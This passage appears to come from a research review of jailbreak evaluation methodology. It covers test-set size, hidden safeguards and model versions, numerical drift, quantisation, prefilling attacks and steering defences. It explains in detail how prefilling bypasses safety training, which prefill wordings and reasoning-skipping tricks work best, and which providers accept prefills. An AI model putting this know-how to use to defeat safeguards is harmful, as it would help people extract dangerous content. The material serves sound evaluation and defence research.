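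The requests in common test sets also differ from much of what real users write. Beyer and colleagues describe them as short, repetitive and almost always in English, with no earlier conversation. They suggest that this lack of variety contributes to blind spots in safety, which would help explain why simple attacks, such as translating a request or putting it in the past tense, can succeed. A low attack success rate on plain AdvBench requests may partly reflect the model's familiarity with their phrasing.

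### Why researchers accept small test sets

Running an attack on more requests can take a lot of computation. Beyer and colleagues calculate that, for each request, GCG's default settings require 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the model) and 500 backward passes, which each take more computation. The forward passes total 12.8 million for 50 requests and 128 million for 500. PAIR takes less computation, but it can still need 60 responses from the target and 60 from the attacker model for each request, not counting any judging.

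Broader test sets also bring practical difficulties. Testing several languages requires people who can write the requests and check the answers in each language, and most automated judges were developed for English. Beyer and colleagues accept that a noisy result from a small test set can still offer insight or show that an idea works.

Beyer and colleagues doubt that small, separately chosen subsets of test requests save effort overall. When each team picks its own requests, the next team has to rerun every older attack and defence to make a fair comparison. They recommend using full datasets where possible, and otherwise suggest that dataset creators define a small standard subset for everyone to use. This would make results easier to compare, but it wouldn't make a small sample more precise. They also found that key results in a 2024 safety study by Guan and colleagues, from a leading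 AI laboratory, would have been statistically inconclusive on public test sets alone.

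## How do model versions and inference software change the result?

A model's name doesn't fully identify the system a researcher tested. The company running a hosted model can change its weights (the numbers learned in training), its system prompt or the filters around it without changing the name. An open model's weights stay fixed once downloaded, but whoever runs the model still chooses how precisely to store them and which software and hardware to use.

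### One set of weights, two products

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two share "identical model weights" and differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5.1 is available to the public. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted users can access it directly.

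Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards screen all traffic with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. If the probe flags an exchange as related to cybersecurity, a separate language model helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles blocked requests. The classifiers fired so consistently in Anthropic's cyber tests that the company considers Fable 5.1's performance on these tasks nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. It therefore reports cyber capability results only for Mythos 5.1, with safeguards off.

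A researcher who asks Fable 5.1 for malware may therefore be testing the classifiers and Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 refuses, the researcher records a failed attack on Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.1's weights didn't produce the refusal. The previous version, Fable 5, similarly handed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model to Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

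Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's description of safeguards in Fable 5 that users cannot see, which apply to requests about building advanced language models. These safeguards limit the quality of the answer through methods such as modifying the prompt, steering the model's activations or making small adjustments to its weights. Jailbreak test sets don't usually include such requests, but an outside tester who got a weak answer to one couldn't tell whether the model lacked the ability or a safeguard had weakened the answer.

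Even within the system card, "Fable 5.1" refers to more than one setup. In the cybersecurity chapter, it means the model with its production classifiers. In the chapter on harmful requests, Anthropic tested the model without those classifiers, either through the API (the interface for software developers) with no system prompt or with the system prompt from claude.ai, its chat website. The requests were plainly harmful, in seven languages, and contained no jailbreaks. The table shows the share of responses that assisted the harm, calculated from the card's figures for harmless responses.

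| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% |

Fable 5.1 had the worst rate of the four models through the API but was nearly tied for the best on claude.ai. Both results are accurate for the setup tested. The API result is more relevant to a company building its own product, and the claude.ai result to someone using the chat website.

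Filters can also hide a change in the model underneath. Suppose an attack gets harmful answers from a model on 40 of 100 requests, and a filter stops 30 of them. The product's ASR is 10%. The next version gives harmful answers to 60 requests, but a better filter stops 55, so the ASR is 5%. The product has become more robust even though the model has become less robust, so anyone who uses the weights without the filter is less protected than before.

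External tests of a finished product can't separate the model's own robustness from the effect of its classifiers. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. Anthropic reports that the attacker obtained useful information on only two, both dual-use. This is good evidence about the product under that attack, but it doesn't show how many of the other 198 questions the model would have refused without classifiers.

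### New versions and new tests

When a company updates a hosted model without renaming it, an old attack may stop working for reasons outsiders can't see. This may be why GCG's published prompts largely stopped working on GPT models. If the company retires the old version, outsiders can no longer repeat the original test.

New versions can also become worse at refusing. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the rate of harmful responses through the API rose from 3.06% (±0.21 percentage points) to 5.33% (±0.73), which is unlikely to be due to chance. On claude.ai, the rate hardly changed. Anthropic attributes most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details, such as how to make an injection safer. The grading was deliberately strict, and many of the flagged responses discouraged drug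 use. These results cover plain requests, and how the model handles them may differ from how well it resists jailbreaks.

This comparison is reasonable because both models' results appear in the same system card. According to the card, older models' figures differ from those in earlier cards because the tests are routinely updated. Comparing Fable 5.1's rate with the one in Fable 5's original card would therefore combine the effects of changing the model and changing the tests.

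Anthropic also changed its main automated jailbreak test between releases. In this test, called rewind-attacker, a language model without safeguards plays a human attacker trying to get help with tasks such as deploying ransomware. It can call the target up to 400 times, and when the target's safeguards block it, it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. For the September card, Anthropic removed two tasks, added seven, upgraded the model that checks for cheating and standardised on eight runs per model. Any of these changes could change the success rate, so Anthropic reran the test on Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

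A replacement test for influence operations, such as networks of fake social media accounts, has new grading rules that count partial help as harmful. Under these rules, a model could receive a worse score for exactly the same responses, without being rerun.

Some changes in behaviour are intentional. Fable 5's safeguards often blocked users from searching source code for security vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1's safeguards allow it because Anthropic considers it more useful to defenders than to attackers. The new version would appear less robust in a test that counted such help as harmful, even though its safeguards were working as intended.

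### How a rounding difference can change an answer

The same weights can give different answers to the same input even under greedy decoding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

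A language model performs a vast number of additions for every token, and their order affects how the results are rounded. That order can depend on the software, the type of graphics processor (GPU) and the batch size, which is the number of requests the system processes together. The rounding differences are tiny and usually don't change which token is most likely, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. For example, the first token of a response might have a 40.01% probability of being "I", as in "I can't help", and a 39.99% probability of being "Here". A rounding difference can make "Here" more likely instead. Because the model generates each token from the text before it, one run may then continue into a refusal and the other into an answer.

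Hosted models often give different responses to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Monteuuis and colleagues sent each of 20 prompts ten times to two Anthropic models at that setting. The exact-match rate between responses was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts were harmless because jailbreak prompts would have broken the provider's terms of service. The experiment therefore measured changes in wording and doesn't show how often a refusal would become an answer.

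### Batch size, hardware and library versions

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured how batch size affects refusals. The initial experiment ran the same prompts at different batch sizes on three open models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, with the temperature at 0. Changing the batch size changed the label on 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of prompts testing general abilities. One reviewer checked 63 of the apparent changes by hand and found that only 17 were genuine. Many of the others were reworded refusals that the automated scoring had misread. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, or roughly one prompt in 600.

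A larger comparison of 15 models found rates from 0% to 2.39%, which may be too high because they came from automated phrase matching without the same manual correction. The changes also partly offset each other, with 159 from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. In a test of 100 requests, batch size would therefore rarely move the ASR by more than a point or two.

Kadadekar then took 55 prompts whose labels had appeared to change and ran them again on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. With the standard settings, 22 labels changed. With a setting that keeps the calculations consistent across batch sizes, no labels or text changed. This is strong evidence that the way the software performed the calculations caused the changes on this system. However, it is hard to predict which prompts will be affected, because only 22 of the 55 labels changed again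 with the standard settings, and only 15 of those changed in the original direction.

The rate may be higher for attack prompts. An attack that searches until it succeeds may stop at a prompt that barely gets past the model's refusals, where a small numerical difference could matter more. Some responses to Alotaibi and Ahmed's attack prompts changed on a rerun despite greedy decoding, but the researchers didn't isolate the effect of batch size.

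Kadadekar's vLLM experiment used one version of vLLM on one type of GPU, so it doesn't show how much a new version or different hardware would change refusals. In principle, both can alter the order of calculations. A new library version can also make larger changes, such as a different default chat template, response length limit or numerical precision. One steering study reported different results under a newer version of the Transformers library. A researcher who records only the model's name and the temperature may not notice if these settings change.

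Small numerical changes of this kind are usually evaluation drift, since nobody has altered the model's safety. But if an update changes the template or another default in a product, the product may actually become more or less safe for its users.

### Quantisation

Quantisation stores a model's weights in fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Developers often release weights in a 16-bit format, while a typical 4-bit format allows only 16 values within each small group of weights. If the weights in a group range from −0.15 to 0.15, the permitted values are 0.02 apart, and a weight of 0.013 becomes 0.01. These changes are built into the stored model, so running the test again won't reveal them, unlike the effects of batch size.

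*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six small open models to see whether quantised versions that still write well also still refuse harmful requests. Eleven versions were made with AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit quantisation methods. In seven of them, the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points even though text quality improved or stayed within 2 points of the original.

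| Model | Method | Change in text quality (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

The refusal rates in the table seem to come from matching refusal phrases, because the study's language-model judge gives smaller changes. With the judge, the largest change was 51 points for GPTQ and 57 points for AWQ. These are still very large, but some of the apparent drop in refusals probably comes from quantised models refusing in words that phrase matching misses.

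Quantisation may not be the only cause of the fall. Versions in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, changed much less. Even at 4 bits, the judged refusal rate of the main GGUF version moved by less than 3 points for every model. The original models appear to have been part of the GGUF series, so the AWQ and GPTQ versions may have run in different software from the originals, perhaps with another chat template. That could also help explain why compression seemed to improve Llama 3.2 1B's writing by 8 points. The results are a good reason to test a quantised model directly, but they don't show how much of the fall came from rounding the weights.

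Other experiments found smaller or mixed effects. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 300 harmful requests. The model complied with 14.7% of them at 16 bits, 13.3% at 8 bits, 11.0% with AWQ and 19.0% with a simpler 4-bit method. With so few requests, differences of about four points could be due to chance.

On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the simpler 4-bit method raised compliance from 56.7% to 77.6%. But 42% of the 4-bit model's responses were incoherent, compared with 3% at 16 bits. Agnihotri and colleagues counted a response as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. In one example, a user asked for an insult and the model kept repeating phrases about "insinuating". The judge may have counted some of this text as compliance because it wasn't a refusal. The model had clearly changed, but the 21-point rise in measured compliance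 may overstate how much more often it gave useful help.

The effect of precision is harder to isolate when the decoding settings also change. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports that, with altered sampling settings, AWQ raised the ASR on Llama 2 7B Chat from 29.8% to 42.4% at 4 bits and to 39.1% at 8 bits. Without those settings, the ASR before quantisation was 0.3%. Comparing 0.3% with 42.4% would greatly exaggerate the effect of quantisation.

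The effect of quantisation may also depend on the type of attack. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) describes the evidence on quantising a finished model as inconclusive, and cites a 2024 study in which quantised models were more resistant to transferred attacks but more vulnerable to direct ones. A transferred attack uses prompts found by a search on another model. Quantisation may disrupt prompts that worked on the original weights without making the model harder to attack with a new search.

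Measuring a model's general accuracy is a poor substitute for testing its safety. Of the models tested in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B best kept its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions at 4 bits, but it also had the largest fall in refusals of harmful medical requests.

### When the average hides the change

Software can also quantise the key-value cache, which stores the results of earlier calculations so that the model doesn't have to repeat them for every new token. This leaves the weights unchanged. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested the effect on 320 HarmBench requests. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B's refusal rate fell from 35.6% to 33.4%, but the model answered 20.2% of the requests it had originally refused, or about 23 requests. The overall rate changed little because about 16 other requests went from compliance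 to refusal.

The refusal rate can rise even when a model starts answering some requests it used to refuse. With a 3-bit cache, Llama 3.1 8B refused 76.6% of requests, up from 65.3%, but it answered 12% of those it had originally refused. Gemma 2 9B was much more stable, and at 4 bits it answered only 0.4% of the requests it had originally refused. A developer who compared only the overall rates would miss most of these changes, including any newly answered requests that were especially dangerous.

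Whether an effect of quantisation counts as drift depends on which model the researcher is making a claim about. If a company offers its users a 4-bit model, a fall in that model's refusal rate is a real loss of safety. The effect is drift when a researcher tests a 4-bit copy to save memory but reports the result under the original model's name. Quantisation can also affect the judge, so the error rates of Gao's compressed judges may not apply to the same models at full precision.

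## Why do prefilling attacks give such different results?

The measured success rate of a prefilling attack can vary widely between test setups, even though the attack, which writes the start of the model's answer, needs no search and little skill. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) measured success rates of 17.3% and 90.5% on GPT-OSS-120B in two versions of their test. Both versions used the same requests, judges and types of prefill, but they differed in how they handled the section where the model reasons before it answers.

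### Why the first words matter

A model generates each token from the text before it, so the opening of an answer strongly affects the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer and has much less effect on later ones. When they sent 330 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize", openings that a prefill would replace.

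The effect is easiest to see by splitting the probability of a harmful answer in two:

probability of a harmful answer = probability of a compliant opening × probability of harm after that opening

Suppose safety training cuts the probability that a model begins with a compliant opening to 0.1%, but leaves the probability that it gives a harmful answer after such an opening at 90%. In an ordinary test, the model gives a harmful answer to fewer than one request in 1,000, so it looks very safe. A prefill supplies the compliant opening every time, so the rate rises to 90%.

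Qi and colleagues found that prefilling can also reduce harmful answers. When they prefilled a short refusal in versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B that had no safety training, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% on Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% on Gemma. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making it open with a refusal. They also compared versions with and without safety training token by token on harmful answers, and the predictions differed most over the first few tokens.

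They suggest that ordinary training does little to teach a model more than this. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse. Training that rewards or penalises the model's own answers also rarely covers this case, because a model that always opens with a refusal almost never reaches the later part of a harmful answer.

To test the idea, they trained Llama 2 7B Chat further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer switches to a refusal. The attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with a five-token prefill, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with a 40-token prefill. The training examples contained up to 100 tokens of harmful text, so the test didn't include prefills longer than those used in training.

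*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for another training method. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer, this method suppressed the unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method, and the paper attributes the models' better resistance to prefills to this stronger suppression. Both experiments support the early-token account, although retraining may have changed more than the depth of the models' refusals.

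*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant turn partway through an answer and examined the model's activations at those tokens. The activations separated harmful from harmless text more clearly as the answer got longer. The separation was much weaker at the ordinary tokens of the answer. So information about harm is still present deep in an answer, even where it no longer has much effect on what the model writes.

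### Length and wording

Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of prefilling attacks, which they called priming attacks, in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*. They compared two kinds of opening on 485 AdvBench requests. One only agreed to the request, while the other continued for a few more words and stopped mid-sentence, just where the harmful content would begin.

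On Llama 2 7B, the success rate was 35.3% for the simple agreement and 90.9% for the longer opening, based on human labels. On Vicuna 7B, the rates were 85.4% and 85.6%, as measured with the safety classifier Llama Guard. The few extra words mattered much more on Llama 2 than on Vicuna, where agreement alone was already enough.

Qi and colleagues tested prefills of different lengths, using the first 5, 10, 20 or 40 tokens of harmful answers written by a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the attack success rates were 42.1%, 51.5%, 56.1% and 57.0% respectively, so the rate rose little beyond 20 tokens. Longer prefills also contained more of the harmful answer, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from that of content.

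Other choices in that test raised or lowered the rate. The researchers left the system prompt empty because this generally made prefilling more successful, and they counted only responses that GPT-4 gave the maximum harm score of 5. Repeating the test with Llama 2's old safety prompt, or also counting scores of 4, could produce a different rate from the same prefills.

Struppek and colleagues tested a much wider range of wordings. Across six large, recent models, a generic sentence of agreement succeeded on 19.6% of requests on average. An agreement that named the topic of the request succeeded on 47.1%, and the most effective of their 23 strategies succeeded on 73.7%. A paper that tests prefilling with a generic agreement could therefore report about a quarter of the success rate of a paper that uses the best of these strategies on the same models.

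### Fifty open-weight models

The largest study of prefilling so far, by Struppek and colleagues, covered 50 open-weight models from six providers. It used 179 requests from ClearHarm, a test set that focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An uncensored model wrote most of the prefills, with five variants of each strategy, for a total of 115 prefilled responses per request.

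Two automated judges evaluated each response. One rated how much the response would help someone cause harm, from 0 to 5, and a response needed at least 4 to pass. The other gave a yes-or-no verdict. In the main results, a response counts as a success only if it passed both.

The two reported rates differ greatly for some models. The best-strategy rate is the highest success rate among the 23 strategies, with five attempts per strategy, one for each variant. The any-strategy rate is the share of requests for which at least one of the 115 prefilled responses succeeds. It's a union rate, like the one for PAIR's different instructions.

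For comparison, they also sent each request 115 times without a prefill. They divided these responses into 23 groups of five, calculated each group's success rate and reported the highest. This five-query baseline gets the same number of attempts as a single strategy, and picking the best of 23 groups gives it a similar chance to benefit from luck.

| Target model | Five plain queries | Best prefill strategy | 115 plain queries | Any prefill strategy |
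|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (0528) | 53.6% | 96.1% | 83.2% | 99.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 16.2% | 96.1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 7.8% | 91.6% | 8.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 0.6% | 75.4% |

Prefilling was clearly responsible for the successful attacks on Kimi K2 Thinking, because sending each request 115 times without a prefill worked for only 8.9% of requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, 115 plain attempts worked for as many requests as five attempts with the best prefill strategy. Reporting only the 98.3% for that model would therefore credit prefilling with many successes that repeating the plain request could have achieved.

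The choice between the two prefilling rates matters most for Qwen3-Next Thinking, where one is 32.4% and the other 75.4%. Repeated plain queries can't explain the gap, but some of it may come from the extra attempts rather than the variety of strategies, as with PAIR's union rate.

Even 75.4% isn't an upper limit for that model, because all 23 strategies were generic. A single strategy that imitated how Qwen3-Next Thinking usually reasons about harmful requests raised the rate from 32.4% to 54.8%, and also ending the reasoning early raised it to 83.8%. A low success rate for standard prefills is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist prefills designed for it.

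The rates also depend on which requests are tested. On StrongREJECT's broader set, DeepSeek-R1's five-query baseline was 17.3% instead of 53.6%, and its best-strategy rate was 66.8% instead of 96.1%. Struppek and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking in 4-bit form to save memory, so those figures may not hold for the full-precision models.

### The reasoning section

Reasoning models work through a problem in a separate section before giving a final answer. The tester has to decide whether to prefill the reasoning or the answer, and whether harmful text in the reasoning counts as a successful attack.

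Struppek and colleagues mainly prefilled the start of the reasoning. Several models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.7, then often wrote detailed harmful instructions in the reasoning but refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these responses as successes, which makes sense for open-weight models because whoever runs the model can read everything it writes. On a service that hides the reasoning, the user would see only a refusal.

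GPT-OSS-120B usually refused when the prefill was in its reasoning. The attack success rate rose from 17.3% to 90.5% when the researchers left the reasoning section empty and prefilled the final answer instead. Part of the increase came from removing the reasoning, since the success rate of the five-query baseline, which used no prefill, also rose from 0.6% to 14.5%.

Skipping the reasoning had the opposite effect on the baseline for Qwen3-32B, lowering it from 27.9% to 5.6%, probably because this model sometimes put harmful details in its reasoning, where the judges could count them. Two testers can therefore report quite different rates "without prefilling" for the same model if only one of them skips the reasoning.

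An instruction to skip the reasoning doesn't always work either. Qwen3-Next and another recent Qwen series usually still reasoned after the inserted marker that should have ended their reasoning. A tester who didn't read the output could record the wrong setup.

Prefilling can also make answers worse. GPT-OSS-120B solved 96.2% of problems on a mathematics benchmark without a prefill. With an empty reasoning section and almost any type of prefill, it scored 10 to 54 percentage points lower.

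The paper doesn't specify whether the 96.2% baseline included reasoning, so some of the loss may come from the missing reasoning rather than the prefill. Nobody checked whether the harmful instructions were correct, so some successful attacks may have produced instructions of little use to a criminal.

### What the judge reads

Suppose each prefill contains the first step of a set of harmful instructions. The model continues the instructions on 40 of 100 requests and immediately refuses the other 60. If the judge sees only the model's own words, the measured success rate is 40%. If the judge sees the whole answer, including the prefill, and counts any harmful content, the rate could be 100%, because the tester wrote harmful content into every answer.

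Struppek and colleagues avoided this by hiding the prefill from both judges. Vega and colleagues tried to keep harmful content out of the prefill. The model that wrote their prefills sometimes included too much of the answer, so they gave it more examples of prefills that only signalled agreement.

Results also depend on how judges score responses that give harmful content and then backtrack. Vega and colleagues counted such a response as harmful if the harmful content was substantial, since an attacker could still use it. Under StrongREJECT's formula, the same response would score zero if the judge classed it as a refusal.

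Llama Guard judged such responses poorly. For the longer opening on Llama 2 7B, it gave a success rate of 66.2%, compared with 90.9% from human labels. The published error counts imply that it flagged about 66% of the harmful responses and 68% of the safe ones, so it didn't distinguish between them. The 68% figure is rough because one person did the labelling and only about 44 responses were safe. Vega and colleagues suspect that Llama Guard relied too much on phrases such as "I'm sorry".

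The two judges in the study of 50 models also gave different results. For Qwen3-Next Instruct, the five-query baseline was 7.8% under one judge and 69.8% under the other. The best prefill strategy scored 88.8% and 99.4% respectively, so prefilling added 81 points under the first judge and about 30 under the second.

Requiring both judges to agree can make a model look more robust than it does under either judge alone. The best-strategy rate for Qwen3-Next Thinking was 87.7% under one judge and 97.2% under the other, but 32.4% when both had to count the same response as a success. On at least a fifth of requests, each judge found a success among the 115 responses, but they never agreed on one. The model's reputation for resisting prefills is partly due to this strict rule. Under the first judge alone, its best-strategy rate was slightly higher than GLM-4.7's 84.4%.

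### Which services accept prefills?

Pasting a prefill into the user's message is a different attack from placing it in the assistant turn, and Li and colleagues' comparison showed that it is usually much weaker. *Prefill-level Jailbreak* (2025) describes the user-message attack as persuading the model, and true prefilling as changing the state from which the model generates. Vega and colleagues point out that a service is protected from true prefilling if it keeps users' text out of the assistant turn.

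Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its responses. Some hosted services also allow prefilling, but several have removed it. *Prefill-level Jailbreak* reported in April 2025 that multiple commercial providers supported prefilling, which developers use to control the format of an answer. Anthropic's documentation still describes the feature but says that models without support for it return an error. These models include Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *migration guide*.

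Trend Micro, a security company, quotes an OpenAI engineer as saying that OpenAI has no plans to allow prefills because they can bypass its safety measures. In 2026 tests for Trend Micro, Kien Do listed OpenAI, AWS Bedrock and, for Claude 4.6, Anthropic among the providers that block prefills. Other providers allow them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest success rate, at 15.7%. In June 2026, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found 22 models that accepted prefills through OpenRouter, which offers models from many companies (*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*). Some of this may have changed since.

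Prefilling results depend partly on how testers count rejected prefills, which are errors rather than refusals by the model. Suppose an attack succeeds on 60% of requests to seven models, while three other models return errors. The average success rate is 60% if the tester leaves out those three and 42% if they count as zero. The second figure measures how well the products resist this attack, but not whether the three models would have continued a harmful answer.

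Software can also hide the rejection. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) announces that its library now adds a user message after the assistant's text when a Claude model doesn't support prefilling. The model then starts a new answer instead of continuing the old one. A prefilling test run through this library would finish without an error but measure the effect of a fake earlier turn. The tester could easily mistake a drop in the attack's success rate after the update for an improvement in the model.

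### When a model notices the prefill

Wang and colleagues studied prefill awareness, a model's ability to recognize that words attributed to it are not its own. They measured both detection and resistance. A model detects a prefill if, when asked afterwards, it correctly identifies the text as inserted by someone else. It resists a prefill if its answer moves away from the prefill's direction, whether or not it detects the insertion.

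The researchers used harmless questions, such as whether the model preferred indie games or blockbusters, since a model given a harmful prefill might stop because of the content and not because it noticed the tampering. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings, then inserted text that argued for or against that answer. The text went into the model's reasoning, the start of its response or a fake earlier turn.

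Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the prefills that opposed its preference, depending on where they were placed, and never flagged its own words as foreign. Detecting a prefill and resisting it often did not happen together. When the prefill was at the start of the answer, Opus 4.5 identified it as foreign but followed it anyway in 28% of cases, and returned to its own preference without identifying the prefill in another 12%.

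How prefill detection affects the interpretation of a jailbreak test depends on the test's purpose. If a developer wants to know whether prefilling works as an attack, resistance counts as real robustness even when it comes from detecting the prefill, because an attacker would face the same resistance. But researchers also use prefills as a shortcut to see what a model would do if it began a harmful answer itself, for example through unlucky sampling. A model that treats the opening as someone else's words may stop more often than it would after its own, so the test could overstate its safety.

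The same problem affects tests that start a model partway through a transcript of misconduct and check whether it continues the misconduct. Opus 4.5 disowned the earlier messages in 88% of these cases. The researchers had no examples of serious misconduct that Opus 4.5 had produced itself, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly disown messages it had written.

Some of the clues were unrelated to who wrote the text. Inspect, a program for running evaluations, had added hidden tags to messages from GPT-5.2 when reloading them. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a sign that it hadn't written the messages, and removing the tags substantially changed how often it denied writing them. A software update that adds or removes such tags could therefore change the result of a prefilling test.

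Making prefills sound more like the target model may not change attack success rates much. When a different model rewrote the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models became much more likely to detect it, but their resistance to it showed little consistent change. Resistance, which affects a jailbreak's success rate, depended mainly on whether the prefill opposed the model's preference. The experiment used only harmless preferences, so whether the same pattern holds for harmful requests is unknown.

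Testers also can't rely on models to mention inserted text they have noticed. When Wang and colleagues simply asked models to continue altered conversations, the models almost never commented on the insertions. Warning them beforehand about possible prefills increased both detection and resistance, but also made them more likely to disown text they had written. Under the most effective prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of prefills in its reasoning, up from about 35%. Wang and colleagues recommend that studies report detection and resistance separately.

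## How are steering-based defences tested?

A prefilling attack replaces the first words of an answer, where much of a model's safety training takes effect. Activation steering can push the model towards refusal at every token, so it seems suited to countering this attack. But the original tests of CAST and AlphaSteer, two steering defences that later papers use for comparison, list no prefilling attacks.

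### Building a refusal vector

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces an activation for every token, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B). The simplest way to build a refusal vector is to run the model on harmful prompts that it refuses and harmless prompts that it answers, and save the activations at one layer, usually at each prompt's last token. The refusal vector is the average activation for the refused prompts minus the average for the answered ones. If activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (1, 3) for refused prompts and (3, 2) for answered ones, the refusal vector would be (−2, 1).

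When the model receives a new prompt, the software adds this vector at the chosen layer:

h′ = h + λr

Here h is the original activation, r is the refusal vector, λ (lambda) is the steering strength and h′ is the activation passed to the next layer. A low strength may have no effect, while a high one can make the output incoherent. Most defences steer several layers, with a separate vector for each.

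Research groups build the steering vector in different ways. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) split 720 harmful prompts into two groups by whether the model refused or complied. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) attached refusing or complying openings to 100 harmless instructions, making 10,000 contrasting pairs. It then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most, instead of subtracting averages. Two papers can therefore test "refusal steering" on the same model but add different vectors.

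Adding the vector to every prompt also makes the model refuse harmless requests. When Lee and colleagues did this to Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with weak safety training, its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 1.0% to 91.8%.

### CAST adds a switch

Lee and colleagues' solution was conditional activation steering (CAST), which adds the refusal vector only if the prompt's activations pass a test:

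h′ = h + gλr

The software sets the switch, g, to 1 or 0 by measuring the similarity between the activation and a second vector, called the condition vector, and comparing that similarity with a threshold. Lee and colleagues derived the condition vector from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and as many harmless ones. They then searched for the layer, threshold and direction of comparison that best separated the two groups.

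The software checks the condition once, while the model processes the prompt. If the condition is met, the software adds the refusal vector for every token of the answer. A prefill could affect this check if the software processes the inserted text along with the prompt, because an agreeable opening might change the similarity used in the check.

The settings are easy to get wrong. For Hermes 2 Pro, the paper describes steering when the similarity at layer 7 is smaller than 0.048. In the appendix code, however, "smaller" means that the threshold is smaller than the similarity, so a user who entered the rule as worded in the text would steer in the opposite cases.

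### AlphaSteer scales the correction

AlphaSteer has no switch. It calculates a correction for each activation, which should be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector for harmful ones:

h′ = h + λΔPh

Here h and h′ are the activations before and after steering, each a list of d numbers, and λ is again the steering strength. P and Δ (delta) are d × d matrices. P removes the part of h that lies in directions common in the activations of harmless prompts, and Δ turns what remains into a change that moves the activation towards refusal.

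To find P, Sheng and colleagues collected activations from about 14,000 harmless prompts and kept the 60% of directions in which those activations were weakest. They then fitted Δ on 2,000 harmful prompts to bring ΔPh as close as possible to the refusal vector, with a penalty on large values to prevent overfitting.

Suppose again that each activation has two numbers, and that ordinary harmless prompts use only the first. P then turns (x, y) into (0, y). If a typical harmful prompt has the activation (3, 2), Δ has to turn (0, 2) into the refusal vector (−2, 1), which it can do by turning (0, y) into (−y, y/2). With λ = 0.5, the results are:

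| Prompt | h | Ph | ΔPh | h′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Typical harmful | (3, 2) | (0, 2) | (−2, 1) | (2, 2.5) |
| Unusual harmless | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0.5) | (2.5, 1.25) |
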